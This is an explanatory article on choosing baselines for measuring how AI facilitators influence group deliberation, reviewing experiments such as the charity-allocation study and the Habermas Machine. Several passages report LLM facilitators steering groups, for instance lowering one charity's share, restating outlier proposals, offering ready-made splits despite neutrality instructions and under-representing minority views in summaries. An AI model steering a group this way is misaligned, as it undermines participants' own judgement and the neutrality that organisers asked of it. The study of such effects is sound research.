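# Baselines for measuring how an AI facilitator influences group deliberation

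## What it means to measure an AI facilitator against a baseline

An AI facilitator is a program that structures a group's discussion without taking part in the decision. It may invite quiet people to speak, keep time, or sum up the arguments so far. Most current ones run on a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT. To measure how far a facilitator changes what groups conclude, researchers compare groups that had one with groups in a comparison condition, called the baseline.

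Suppose 25 residents discuss whether their town should put new charging points for electric cars in the districts that already have the most electric cars. An AI facilitator runs the discussion, and at the end 14 of the 25, or 56%, are in favour. That figure alone doesn't show how much the AI influenced the result. Without a facilitator, the same residents might also have ended at 56%, in which case the AI made no difference to the result. If they would have ended at 40% or 70%, the AI made a large difference, raising support in the first case and lowering it in the second. A vote before the discussion wouldn't isolate the AI's effect either. If 48% were in favour at the start, the rise of eight points combines the effects of the AI, the arguments the residents brought with them and the hour they spent thinking about the question. Measuring the AI's effect requires a baseline for where the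 group would have ended otherwise, and there are several possible alternatives to compare against.

### Deliberation, framing and steering

The charging-point proposal comes from the Alan Turing Institute's *Deliberative Values*, a teaching text on public engagement. Following Bächtiger and colleagues (2018), the text minimally defines deliberation as "mutual communication that involves weighing and reflecting on preferences, values, and interests" on a matter that concerns everyone. Deliberation in this sense is separate from voting and comes before it. Most residents might approve the proposal as good for the environment if it went straight to a vote, but if they talk first, somebody may notice that the districts with the most electric cars are also well-off, so the money would go where people need it least.

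Framing is the wording, order and emphasis used to present an issue and its options, such as whether the group hears first about the climate or about the well-off districts. Druckman (2001), in *The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence*, separates two kinds of framing effect. Equivalency effects come from saying the same thing in different words. In the mid-1970s, between 44 and 48% of Americans would "not allow" a Communist to give a speech, but only about 22% would "forbid" it. Emphasis effects come from drawing attention to different considerations, as in the charging-point case. Order can have an emphasis effect. When pollsters asked Americans whether the United States should let in Communist newspaper reporters, 36% said yes. The figure was 73% when pollsters first asked whether a Communist country should let in American reporters. A facilitator cannot avoid choosing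 words, order and emphasis whenever it opens a topic or sums one up.

Steering is a shift in a definite direction in what groups conclude, relative to a named baseline, whether or not anyone intended it. This is a weaker charge than manipulation. Druckman reviews several standards for manipulation, including that a person ends up with preferences they would not hold if they had the best available information. He points out that all of them depend on what people would have preferred under other circumstances, which scholars often leave ill-defined. A claim of steering doesn't require showing harm, but it still depends on a comparison, so anyone who says "the AI steered the residents" has to name the baseline, such as groups that had no facilitator.

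### Process and content interventions

Researchers on meetings divide facilitation into process and content. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2026) describes process interventions as those that structure a discussion by setting an agenda, keeping time, managing who speaks or helping the group pull its points together. In a content intervention, the facilitator adds something of its own, such as a recommendation, a judgement or new information. *Meeting Facilitation* (Miranda and Bostrom, 1999) had already found that process facilitation improved how meetings went and that content facilitation made them go worse.

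An AI facilitator that sticks to process can still steer a group's decision. Calling on a silent member, for example, is a clear process intervention, but it may change the vote if that member is the only one who knows which districts the charging points are going to.

Summaries are even harder to classify. A summary counts as process because everything in it came from the members, but whoever writes it frames the discussion by deciding what to leave out, what to put first and how strongly to state each point. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 LLMs on summarising opinions from a pool of 3,000 that people had written on ten public questions. The summaries tended to under-represent minority stances. If 11 of the 25 residents oppose the charging points and the summary gives them half a line, the group gets a wrong picture of where it stands. Facilitators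 can also give outlying views too much weight. In a charity-allocation experiment by Parisi, Thain and colleagues, reported in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), the facilitators often repeated and formalised outlier proposals.

A slanted summary can shift the attitudes of people who read it alone. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) reports an experiment in which 2,004 participants looked at mock search pages on debated public issues. Those who saw an AI summary reported attitudes closer to the summary's stance than those who saw none. Groups may be harder to influence. In *Framing and Deliberation*, Druckman and Nelson (2003) studied how conversation changes the effect of framing by politicians and other elites. Conversations that included conflicting perspectives eliminated the framing effect, while those that included only common perspectives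 did not. This suggests that a slanted summary would have the most influence in a group whose members already agree. But a facilitator is present throughout the discussion, so it can reintroduce a framing after the members have argued against it and removed its effect.

Whether an intervention counts as process or content can depend on whose definition is used. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) built a facilitator that could summarise the discussion, nudge a quiet member, or play devil's advocate by putting forward an alternative when the group seemed close to consensus. After each message from a participant, one LLM scored all three moves from 0 to 100 for how much they would help. If the best score was above 70, a second LLM call wrote the message. Córdova and colleagues describe these moves as intervening on the process, and they hid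 the facts about the options from the LLM so that it could not know which one was right. But a message that brings up candidate B just as the group settles on candidate A looks a lot like content under Alsobay and colleagues' definition, which includes introducing new perspectives. Hiding the facts stops the AI from giving away the answer, but the AI can still push the group toward or away from an option.

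### The influence estimate

Y(AI) is the outcome a group would reach with the AI, and Y(b) is the outcome the same group would reach under baseline b. The AI's effect on that group is Y(AI) − Y(b). In the residents' case, Y is the share in favour.

This way of writing it comes from a standard statistical framework set out by Holland (1986) in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, who stresses that "the effect of a cause is always relative to another cause". On this view, an AI facilitator has an effect only in comparison with something else the group could have had.

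The main obstacle is that nobody can observe both outcomes on the same unit, which Holland called the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. The 25 residents deliberated either with the AI or without it. People sometimes get around this by trying both conditions on the same unit and assuming it stays the same, as with a light switch flicked on and off. This works badly for groups, because residents who have already argued about charging points for an hour are no longer the same group when they do it again with a facilitator.

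The statistical way round gives up on the single group and looks for an average. Researchers gather many groups, let chance decide which get the AI and which get the baseline, and compare the two averages. The result is the influence estimate:

influence estimate = E[Y(AI)] − E[Y(b)]

Here E is the average over groups. Because the groups were assigned at random, the two sets should differ systematically only in the condition they received.

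Experimenters assign whole groups rather than individuals because group members hear the same facilitator and each other, so their final opinions are not independent. Each group therefore counts as one observation, and the 414 people in Córdova and colleagues' experiment provide 138 observations.

In that experiment, each group of three had to choose the best of three candidates for a faculty job. This was a hidden profile task, in which a group can find the best option only by pooling facts that each member holds alone. Every member saw six attributes for each candidate, four public and two private, and each member's set pointed to a different candidate. The outcome Y is 1 if all three members chose the right candidate and 0 otherwise. Without facilitation, 15 of 46 groups succeeded (32.6%). When the LLM wrote to the whole group, 26 of 46 succeeded (56.5%), and the result was the same when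 it wrote to each member privately. The influence estimate for either version is 56.5 − 32.6, or about 24 percentage points.

Córdova and colleagues estimate that the odds of success with either version were 2.69 times the odds without facilitation. The estimate is rough because there were so few groups. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 6.28, so the true effect could be slight or very large.

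The estimate is also an average, so it can hide effects that differ between groups. If an AI raised support by ten points in half of the groups and lowered it by ten in the other half, the estimate would be zero even though every group had changed. Such an AI would hardly be harmless, but it would not count as steering overall because its effects would have no consistent direction.

### How the baselines connect

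Now suppose (the numbers are invented) that groups like the residents' average 50% in favour with no facilitator, 58% with a human facilitator and 56% with the AI. Against no facilitator the AI's influence is +6 points. Against the human it is −2. Both figures are correct, and a simple identity links them:

E[Y(AI)] − E[Y(human)] = (E[Y(AI)] − E[Y(none)]) − (E[Y(human)] − E[Y(none)])

Expanding the brackets on the right-hand side cancels E[Y(none)] and leaves the left-hand side. The AI's effect against a human therefore equals its effect against no facilitator minus the human's effect against no facilitator, which here is 6 − 8 = −2. The same relationship holds in the four-condition experiment by Alsobay and colleagues, where the differences in the average number of facts that groups shared were 2.9 − 0.43 = 2.47.

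A score of zero against a human facilitator means that the AI and the human shift groups by the same amount, so the AI may still be influencing them. Both might shift groups by eight points, or neither might shift them at all. If the human shifts groups eight points toward the proposal, an AI that has no effect on where groups end up would score −8, and a critic could accuse it of steering people away from the proposal.

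E[Y(none)] cancels only if it is the same quantity in both comparisons, which requires the same outcome, the same sort of groups and the same task. If the AI's effect comes from online strangers choosing a job candidate and the human's effect comes from neighbours arguing about roads, subtracting one from the other doesn't give the effect of using an AI facilitator instead of a human one.

If groups with an AI facilitator differ significantly from groups with no facilitator, and groups with a human facilitator do not, that doesn't show that the AI differs from the human. The difference between the AI and the human has its own margin of error and needs its own test.

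### Direction, agreement and accuracy

So far Y has been a share in favour in one example and a right answer in the other, which are different kinds of outcome. An outcome can be a direction, such as support for an option or the share of a budget that goes to it. It can be a degree of agreement, meaning how close the members' positions end up. It can also be accuracy, which requires a right answer that the experimenter knows. Hidden profile tasks have a right answer because their designers build one in, but the question about charging points has none.

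A null result on one of these measures is little evidence about the others. Suppose three residents would rate the proposal 40, 50 and 60 out of 100 without the AI, and rate it 50, 60 and 70 with it. Average support has risen by ten points, but agreement is unchanged. If they would have given 30, 50 and 70 without the AI and all give 50 with it, agreement is complete but average support is unchanged. Parisi and colleagues found the first pattern with real money, since some charities' shares shifted by up to 5.5 percentage points while agreement did not change significantly. Process measures can also improve without better results. In Miranda and Bostrom's study, better meeting processes were accompanied by greater satisfaction but had no impact on the quality of what the groups produced.

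A single measure can also mix outcomes. Córdova and colleagues count a group as correct only if all three members chose the right candidate, and the odds of a unanimous vote were more than four times as high in their facilitated groups as in the groups without facilitation. A group that would have split two to one for the right candidate counts as a failure, but it becomes a success if the LLM helps persuade the third member. Some of the 24-point gain in accuracy may therefore be a gain in agreement. Better pooling of facts probably explains part of it, because groups that shared one LLM brought out 2.3 private facts about the right candidate on average, against 1.7 without facilitation. But groups whose members got private messages brought out only 1.9, not significantly more than the unfacilitated groups, and they were right as often as the groups that shared one LLM.

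### Four baselines and four senses of neutrality

Each of the following baselines would give a different number to compare with the residents' 56%, and each is based on a different idea of neutrality.

- The no-AI baseline consists of comparable groups that deliberate with no AI and no facilitator, and neutrality here is the absence of intervention.
- The human-facilitator baseline consists of comparable groups under a person whose training the researchers must state, and neutrality here is the impartial conduct of a role, like a referee's.
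- The briefing baseline consists of people who have read prepared materials, with or without discussing them, and neutrality here is balanced content, or the "balanced, factual information" that Blacksher and colleagues (2012) call for in a passage on the DECIDERS Project's *public deliberation* page.
- The random-framing baseline consists of groups that each get a framing by chance from a stated set, and neutrality here is the symmetry of a fair lottery, in which no framing has a better chance than any other.

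## Comparing with groups that deliberate without AI

The most direct way to measure an AI facilitator's influence is to run the same discussion with and without it. Suppose researchers recruit 80 groups of residents to discuss the charging points. They give every group the same question, background information and hour to talk. They assign an AI facilitator to 40 groups chosen at random, and the other 40 talk among themselves. Afterwards each resident votes privately, and the researchers compare the two sets of groups.

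Dropout can bias this comparison. If the AI irritates opponents of the charging points and some of them leave, the people remaining in the AI groups will look more favourable to the charging points even though the AI changed nobody's mind. Researchers can check whether dropout was similar in every condition, as Li, Qian and colleagues did in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) after losing about a fifth of their 1,465 recruits.

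### What the control groups do instead

"Without AI" can describe several different controls, and each gives a different influence estimate.

In some studies, the control group doesn't discuss anything. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) analysed two large online events where people from many countries deliberated about technology policy. The control group answered the same survey twice, without reading or discussing anything in between. Their opinions still moved closer together, apparently because being asked a question once makes people reconsider it. Among people who deliberated, opinions converged on some issues and spread out on others. Without the control group, a researcher could easily have credited deliberation with agreement that comes from repeating the survey.

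A survey-only control can't isolate a facilitator's effect. People who deliberated in these events also read briefing materials, questioned expert panels and spoke in turns of up to 45 seconds under an automated moderator, so any difference from the control group reflects the combined effect of all these elements. An experiment on Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, an AI mediator, used a slightly fuller control in which people read one another's opinions.

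To isolate the AI's effect, control groups need to have the same discussion without a facilitator. In an early example, *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* by Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) paired 1,574 Americans with somebody who disagreed with them about gun laws. In some pairs, the language model GPT-3 suggested more polite or understanding ways for one partner to phrase messages. The other partner rated these conversations about four percentage points higher for quality, but views on gun policy moved no more than in the control chats. Argyle and colleagues also compared chats of equal length, by counting how many suggestions each control chat would have received. This comparison is valid only if the AI doesn't affect how long people keep talking.

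Even this control leaves some differences unmatched, because a facilitator's messages not only give advice but also add reading and remind members of the task. Li and colleagues dealt with a similar problem in an experiment with 391 groups of three, in which an AI helped people reflect on a policy before they discussed it. Some participants spent seven minutes answering the AI's questions about what they knew, what they were assuming and how an opponent might reason. Others spent the same time writing answers to similar questions alone, and the rest watched an irrelevant video.

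Discussion quality was 0.31 standard deviations higher after reflection with the AI than after the video. It was also 0.27 standard deviations higher than after solitary writing, so having seven minutes to think about the policy probably doesn't explain much of the benefit. These results call for caution because the same model, Gemma 4, both guided the reflection and scored the discussions, although the researchers checked its scores against another model and against human judgements of 108 messages.

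Participants who used the AI changed their opinions mainly while reflecting, before they met their group, whereas those without it changed theirs mainly during the discussion. A researcher who first measured opinions at the start of the discussion would have missed much of the AI's effect.

Other controls match different parts of the experience. In *DeliberationBench* (2026), control participants chatted with the AI about travel, so they also had contact with a chatbot. Alsobay and colleagues gave some groups a one-time message about sharing information.

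Suppose, again with invented numbers, that support for the charging points averages 47% among residents who only answer the survey twice, 50% in groups that discuss it unaided, 54% in groups that get automatic reminders to hear from everyone, and 56% in groups with the AI. The AI's influence is then +9, +6 or +2 points, depending on the comparison group. The +9 includes the effect of discussion itself, which the other two figures exclude. The +2 also excludes whatever the reminders would have achieved.

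### The charity-allocation experiment

Parisi and colleagues used unaided discussion as the control in an experiment with $7,200 of real donations. Their main test, Study 2, involved 675 people in 225 groups of three. Each group completed one round with no facilitator and one with each of two AI facilitators, in random order. In each round, members divided a budget among three charities on their own, discussed it by text for five minutes, then divided it again on their own. Participants knew that groups whose members agreed more would have more say over the final donations.

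Both facilitators ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash and differed only in their instructions. The summarising facilitator recapped views, pointed out contrasts and suggested next steps. The principles facilitator looked for six problems, such as uneven participation or agreement without reasons, and had a response for each. It had instructions to stay silent if it found none. Both facilitators also had instructions to be neutral and not to introduce their own ideas.

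Parisi and colleagues measured agreement on a scale from 0 to 100, where 100 means all three members chose identical splits. Their results for Study 2 include the following averages.

| | No facilitator | Summarising AI | Principles AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in agreement during discussion | 28.9 | 31.8 | 26.4 |
| Share for the Global Fund for Women, compared with no facilitator | – | −3.8 points | −5.5 points |
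| "I felt heard and understood", out of 5 | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Unevenness of turns (variance within the group) | 2.22 | 2.39 | 2.14 |
| Words written by the three members | 134 | 128 | 132 |
| Words written by the AI | 0 | 186 | 120 |

The differences in agreement were not statistically significant. But the groups had little room to improve, since at least half of the unaided discussions ended in complete agreement. The task also rewarded agreement, and five minutes isn't long enough for a serious dispute. The null result is therefore weak evidence of how an AI would affect agreement among neighbours with conflicting interests.

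Groups still gave the Global Fund for Women a smaller share of the money with either AI than without one, which Parisi and colleagues call "algorithmic steering". By a rough calculation that ignores the extra weight for agreement, the two shifts together cost the charity about $65, compared with the $712 it received from Study 2. That sum is small, but the same percentage shift in a city budget would involve a large amount of money.

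### How strong is the evidence of steering?

Parisi and colleagues designed Study 2 to test agreement, and they describe the steering analysis as exploratory. With nine charities and two facilitators, there were 18 comparisons. If the AI had no effect, about one of the 18 would be expected to pass the usual 5% significance threshold by chance. They mention no correction for this. The Bonferroni correction, which is common and strict, would divide the threshold by the number of comparisons, giving 0.05 / 18 = 0.0028. The reported p-values for the Global Fund for Women are below 0.001, so that result would still be significant after the correction.

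A bigger problem is that group members influence each other, so their responses aren't independent. The paper used Welch's t-test, which compares two averages and assumes independent observations. The paper doesn't state whether each observation was a person or a group. On average, about 75 groups, or 225 people, discussed a given charity under each condition. If the test treated each person as an observation, it probably overstated how much evidence there was, whereas using group averages would have handled the problem correctly.

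The size of the overstatement depends on ρ, the correlation between the final answers of people in the same group. For groups of three, the variance of an average is larger than the independent-observations formula gives by a factor of

1 + (3 − 1)ρ

If members always end in complete agreement, ρ is 1 and the factor is 3, so the standard error should be √3, or about 1.7, times as large. A result that just reached p = 0.001 would have a t-value of about 3.3. The adjustment would reduce the t-value to 1.9 and raise the p-value to about 0.06. To remain significant after both this adjustment and the correction for 18 comparisons, a result would need an original t-value of at least about 5.2. The paper reports only that p was below 0.001, so readers can't tell whether the t-value was that large.

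Allocations to the Global Fund for Women fell under both facilitators, but these results don't independently confirm each other because both comparisons use the same unaided discussions. If the groups that discussed this charity without AI happened to be unusually generous to it, both facilitators would appear to have lowered its share. The analysis compared final allocations, so it didn't subtract any difference that existed before the discussions began.

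Carry-over is also a risk, because every group experienced all three conditions. About two-thirds of the unaided rounds came after at least one round with an AI, and members may have imitated the AI. This would make the conditions more alike, so it is more likely to have hidden an effect than to have created one. In the first round, where carry-over was impossible, agreement rose by 25.1 points without AI, 29.6 with the summarising facilitator and 28.4 with the principles facilitator. These differences are still well within the margin of error. The paper gives no first-round figures for individual charities.

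The shift away from the Global Fund for Women is a plausible sign that the AI facilitator steered the groups. Researchers need to test this by repeating the experiment, with the charity named in advance and the group as the unit of analysis.

The steering claim from Study 1 is weaker. That study compared Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5 mini in 68 groups, with a different model in each round. Parisi and colleagues report that Gemini raised donations to the International Fund for Animal Welfare relative to an "all-human baseline". But Study 1 had no rounds without AI, so it can show that the models differ from one another but not how any of them compares with no AI. The paper doesn't explain where the baseline came from. If it came from the unaided rounds of Study 2, participants weren't randomly assigned to the two conditions, and differences between the two sets of participants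 could explain the result.

### Can repeating outlying proposals explain it?

Parisi and colleagues suggest that the facilitators shifted allocations by repeating unusual proposals. After the AI restates a proposed split in exact numbers, members may treat it as a starting point or as more official than it was. This would also explain why the largest shifts tended to be for charities on which people's allocations varied most, since those are the charities with outlying proposals to repeat.

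A transcript from Study 1 shows how this could happen. One participant wanted to give 40% to each of two animal charities and 20% to housing for orphans. Another preferred an extreme split, with 50% for each animal charity and nothing for the orphans, but offered to change. Gemini restated both splits, and the first participant said that 50–50 would be fine too. Gemini then proposed 50/50/0 and kept asking the members to confirm it until all three had done so, which made it the group's decision. However, all three participants had initially favoured the animals, so they might have chosen the same split without Gemini.

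The explanation comes from reading transcripts, and the experiment had no condition in which the AI didn't repeat outlying proposals. It also doesn't by itself explain why the average fell. Repeating outliers could raise or lower a charity's share, so the average would fall only if the outlying proposals for the Global Fund for Women were mostly low or the AI repeated the low ones more often. The share also fell more with the principles facilitator, although summarising was the other facilitator's main job.

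Some of the AI's influence may have been less subtle. In another transcript from Study 1, GPT-5 mini opened by offering three ready-made splits, one of them labelled "urgent need", and a participant replied "option b". Offering splits is an intervention in content rather than process, which the prompts in Study 2 forbade but the prompt in Study 1 did not.

### Feeling included and being included

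Most participants in Study 2 preferred having an AI facilitator. They cited inclusivity 196 times across the two versions, more than any other reason for preferring an AI. Yet the AI didn't make participation more equal. Although the principles facilitator invited quiet members to speak 251 times, turns were about as uneven as in the unaided rounds. Members also took slightly fewer turns with either AI, about 14 per discussion compared with 15 without one. The summarising facilitator wrote more words than all three members combined.

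Parisi and colleagues call this an "illusion of inclusion", but participants reported feeling more heard only when they looked back and explained which version they preferred, not when they rated each round straight afterwards. The researchers also claim that participants trusted the facilitated process more, but their survey had no questions about trust, and average satisfaction was 4.5 out of 5 in all three conditions.

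However, counting turns is a crude measure of inclusion. Someone who speaks twice and sees both points in the AI's summary may have more influence than someone who speaks six times and gets no response. Checking whose proposals ended up in the final allocation would be a better test.

### When moving away from the baseline is an improvement

The charity money had no correct split, so the experiment can't show whether the shift made the decisions better or worse. In the hiring experiment by Córdova and colleagues, one of the three candidates was the right choice, so a departure from the no-AI baseline can be judged as better or worse. The right choice was candidate A, who had four "exceptional" ratings while the others had three each, but only one of A's four was visible to everybody. Either version of the LLM raised the proportion of groups that unanimously chose A from 32.6% to 56.5%.

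It is less clear how this came about. The paper reports how the odds of a unanimous vote differed between conditions, and readers can use those odds to calculate how many groups were unanimous but wrong.

| Groups out of 46 | No facilitator | LLM writing to members privately | LLM writing to the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous for the right candidate | 15 | 26 | 26 |
| Unanimous for a wrong candidate | 8 | 11 | 12 |
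| Split vote | 23 | 9 | 8 |

Split votes changed the most, falling from half of the groups to fewer than one in five. Among unanimous groups, the share that chose correctly barely changed, from 65% without the LLM to 70% and 68% with it. Of the 14 or 15 extra unanimous votes, 11 went to the right candidate. Only about a third would have if the LLM had just pushed split groups to agree on anyone at all. The LLM seems to have helped groups agree, usually on the right candidate. It also led a few more groups to agree on the wrong one, which could matter a lot in a real hiring committee, where a split vote may prompt the members to look again.

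Unaided groups often failed to share enough facts, and sharing them didn't always lead to the right choice. In 20 of the 46 groups, only one member had seen enough by the end to identify A as the best candidate, and just five of those groups chose A. In another 15, all three members had seen enough, but six of those groups still didn't choose A unanimously. When the LLM wrote to members privately, fewer groups (12) were fully informed, but 10 of them chose A.

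The comparison doesn't show which part of the AI's help mattered. The version that wrote to the whole group wasn't given the candidates' ratings, but its instructions listed which member held information on which topics, such as teaching and mentorship. Unaided members had no such list. The LLM's summaries also counted the "exceptional" ratings mentioned so far for each candidate, which is almost exactly the sum the task required. A control group with a list of who knew what and a shared score sheet might have done just as well. Córdova and colleagues didn't include one, so their result is evidence that this combination of help is better than none, but not that an LLM has to provide it.

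The gain may not be the same on other tasks of this kind. Córdova and colleagues acknowledge an earlier finding by Alsobay and colleagues that an LLM led groups to share more information without reliably making their decisions more accurate.

### Is the unaided group the right reference?

Measuring an AI facilitator's influence against a no-AI baseline treats the unaided group as the natural reference point. This has some appeal, because a group's decision seems more its own when a company's software hasn't shaped it.

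The objection is that unaided groups are also subject to influence. Córdova and colleagues review research showing that a few voices often dominate a discussion, that groups spend more time on what everyone already knows than on what one person knows, and that they often commit to an early favourite. Suppose that in each unaided group, a forceful resident who likes the charging points raises average support to 70%. An AI that gives the others time to speak might lower the average to 56%. Measured against this baseline, the AI steered the groups by −14 points, though it may only have reduced one person's influence in each group. The steering estimate would be correct, but it shouldn't be read as a measure of harm.

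Córdova and colleagues chose a baseline with no facilitator because most group interactions don't have one, and trained facilitators are expensive and hard to arrange. Parisi and colleagues defend the same baseline by noting that nobody hires a professional for a five-minute meeting, so the realistic alternative to an AI is no facilitator. They also point out that human facilitators differ from one another, which would make a comparison with them noisier.

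Comparing AI-facilitated groups with unaided ones is a good way to predict what would change if a workplace added an AI to its meetings. That prediction doesn't require unaided groups to reach fair or well-informed conclusions, and the comparison doesn't show that they do. It is therefore a mistake to treat a difference between the groups as proof that the AI distorted the decision, or the lack of one as proof that the decision was sound.

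Unaided discussion may also stop being the realistic alternative. Córdova and colleagues note that people increasingly bring their own LLM assistants into meetings. If this becomes normal, a comparison with a group that has no AI will no longer predict what an AI facilitator would add. Participants in online experiments can also use their own assistants, which would contaminate the "no-AI" groups. In one of the charity transcripts, a participant posted a long, polished paragraph justifying a 40/30/30 split and followed it with "Guy how about this". That person may just write well, but researchers who recruit strangers over the internet can't easily make sure that a "no-AI" group is really without AI.

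The practical defence is weakest for formal public deliberation. A citizens' assembly on the charging points would normally have a human facilitator, so if the town brought in an AI, it would probably replace that person. For that decision, the residents need to know how the two compare.

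## Comparing with a human facilitator

The human-facilitator baseline measures what changes when an AI does a job a person would otherwise do. Suppose the town has already hired facilitators for its assembly on the charging points when a company offers to run the groups with an AI. To compare the two, researchers would randomly assign some groups to the AI and the rest to the hired facilitators.

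### What has to be equal

Researchers need to specify what kind of human facilitator they used, because "human facilitator" can mean anyone from a professional with twenty years' experience to a volunteer who has just read a page of instructions. They also need to rule out other differences that could be mistaken for a difference between AI and human facilitators.

- Both need the same instructions. If the AI has to find agreement and the person only has to keep time, they are doing different jobs.
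- Both need the same information. An AI that reads every member's private notes has an advantage over a person who only hears what members say aloud.
- Both should say about as much. Readers often rate longer statements higher, and a facilitator that sends more messages has more chances to influence the group.
- Both should get the same number of revisions. A second draft that answers the group's complaints will probably beat a first draft, whoever writes it.
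- Both should work in the same medium, since a typed chat and a meeting in the town hall may go differently under any facilitator.

An AI can draft a statement in seconds, while a person needs several minutes. If researchers match the two strictly by slowing the AI down or capping its messages, they learn whether it makes better choices than a person under the same limits. A town deciding whether to buy the AI has a broader question, because it would be getting the AI's speed too. Either comparison is reasonable as long as the researchers say which one they ran.

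The human condition also needs enough different people in it, because groups with the same facilitator share that person's habits. If F facilitators lead G groups in equal shares, the variance of the average outcome is

σ_f² / F + σ_g² / G

where σ_f is the standard deviation between facilitators and σ_g is the standard deviation between groups that have the same facilitator. Suppose these are 5 and 10 points, and there are 40 groups. With a different facilitator for each group, the standard error of the average is 1.8 points. With only four facilitators it is 3.0 points, and even an unlimited number of groups would only bring it down to 2.5. A gap between the AI and "people" could then come from the habits or biases of those four people.

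### How the Habermas Machine writes a statement

Much of the debate about this baseline starts from an experiment that Tessler, Bakker and colleagues reported in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). They built the Habermas Machine, a mediator named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, and tested it on residents of the United Kingdom in 2023. It ran on versions of Chinchilla, a language model now several generations old, so its scores are weak evidence of how a current model would do, but the experiment's design is still worth studying closely.

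A group of about five people gets a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each person has five minutes to write their opinion in a private paragraph, which averages 65 words. A language model then drafts 16 candidate statements for the group. Tessler and colleagues trained this model on statements that earlier groups rated highly. A second, smaller model predicts from each member's opinion how that person would rank the 16 candidates. The system uses the predicted rankings to hold a simulated election and returns the winning statement.

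The election uses the Schulze method, which compares candidates in pairs by counting how many rankings put one above the other. A candidate that wins all its pairings wins the election, and further rules apply if none does. Comparing candidates in pairs prevents near-duplicates from splitting the vote. Suppose three of the five members want to lower the voting age, and the system has drafted three almost identical statements in favour and one against. If each member voted only for a favourite, the three supporters might each pick a different version, and the statement against would win with two votes. In paired comparisons, every statement in favour beats the one against by three to two.

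In the full procedure, the system produces several statements this way. Members rank them, and everyone privately writes a criticism of the top-ranked one. The system uses the criticisms to draft revised statements, and the members rank those too. Finally, they choose between the top-ranked initial statement and the top-ranked revised one. The procedure takes about 15 minutes per question, and the members never talk to each other.

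### The contest with human mediators

Tessler and colleagues recruited 75 groups of six and chose one member of each at random to be the mediator. In each of four rounds, the group saw one statement by the Habermas Machine and one by its mediator. The mediators got instructions on how to write a statement that the other five would endorse, and they earned a bonus each time the group preferred their statement to the machine's. The bonuses could add up to roughly half of their basic pay.

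Members preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the person's 44%. The researchers' statistical model, which allows for repeated answers from the same people and groups, estimated the machine's chance of being preferred at 57.5% (95% confidence interval 53.5% to 61.4%). The whole interval is above 50%, so the machine had a real but modest advantage. Members also endorsed its statements more strongly and rated their quality higher.

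The contest was fair in that neither the Habermas Machine nor the human mediators had a criticism round, so members compared first drafts. But it didn't test how the two would compare if both could revise. In other groups, members preferred the Habermas Machine's revised statement to its initial one between 64% and 68% of the time. In a further experiment with 50 groups, revisions that used the members' criticisms ranked above revisions written without them, so people weren't just favouring the latest statement. Human mediators might have gained as much from reading criticisms of their own drafts.

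The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words to the mediators' 105, even though the researchers had tried in several pilots to get people to write more. Longer statements did better on every measure. Members still endorsed the machine's statements more strongly after a correction for length, but the article does not make the same claim about the rankings behind the 56%.

The comparison was most unequal in experience. Tessler and colleagues trained the Habermas Machine on data from 2,473 people in 578 groups, and it could discard 15 drafts for each one it showed. The mediators, whom the researchers describe as "nonprofessional", were ordinary participants with a briefing and four attempts. The result therefore shows that the machine could beat a motivated beginner, a weaker baseline than the facilitator a town would hire.

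A panel of 155 people who were not in the groups also rated the statements. They rated the machine's statements as clearer and more informative than the beginners', better at capturing the majority's view, and less likely to express the writer's own opinion. Their ratings showed no significant difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view, which are the two measures that matter most for steering.

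The town may also need a different kind of help from what the Habermas Machine provides. Tessler and colleagues call their system a "caucus mediator", which meets each party privately and then proposes something they might all accept. A facilitator at a citizens' assembly mostly helps people talk to one another. Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that the machine's design puts too much weight on agreement, confines people to a private space and limits them to producing and evaluating opinions. On this view, the human mediators in the contest also did only part of a facilitator's job, so beating them doesn't show that the machine could replace someone who runs a meeting. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that their system can't check facts or keep a discussion on topic, and they suggest using it as one part of a larger process.

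### Did the mediator change anyone's mind?

Every group in the contest read both the machine's statement and the person's, so we can't tell how opinions would have changed if a group had worked with only the machine or only the person. A preference for one statement therefore doesn't measure its influence on opinions.

In separate experiments on opinions, Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the percentage of group members who agreed with a position minus the percentage who disagreed. A group that splits four to one scores 80 − 20 = 60. The average score rose by 8.6, 9.3 and 5.9 points in three sets of groups that used the Habermas Machine (349 groups in all), or about eight points overall. When one member of a group that is split three to two joins the majority, the score rises from 20 to 60, so the average gain is what would result if this happened in one of every five cases. Participants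 said that their view was unchanged after 60% of the rounds and that it had moved closer to the group's after 30%.

Members might have converged just because they learned what the others thought. To check this, the researchers recruited another 75 groups, whose members read and rated one another's opinions but saw no group statement. Agreement in these groups fell by half a point, which is indistinguishable from no change. The difference from the mediated groups was statistically significant.

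Reading other people's opinions is therefore unlikely to explain the eight points. But the mediated groups also had a shared statement to react to, a round of criticism and more rankings to think about. They were also recruited separately, so differences between the participants could have contributed. The comparison supports the claim that this kind of mediation brings people together, but it doesn't show that an AI has to do the mediating.

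In an exploratory analysis of the contest with human mediators, views converged by a similar amount in the rounds that the human won. Tessler and colleagues take this as a sign that the convergence may come from the procedure and not from anything distinctive about the AI. They may be right, but members in those rounds had also read the Habermas Machine's statement, which could have influenced them even though they ranked it second. The rounds that the human won also weren't selected at random. People probably won more often when they wrote well or when the group was easy to bring together, and groups like that might have converged anyway. A firm answer would require randomly assigning some groups to see only the machine's statements and others to see only a person's.

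Knowing exactly how a facilitator affects agreement would not show whether it steers the group, because members can come to agree more without any change in average support.

### A test for bias without a control group

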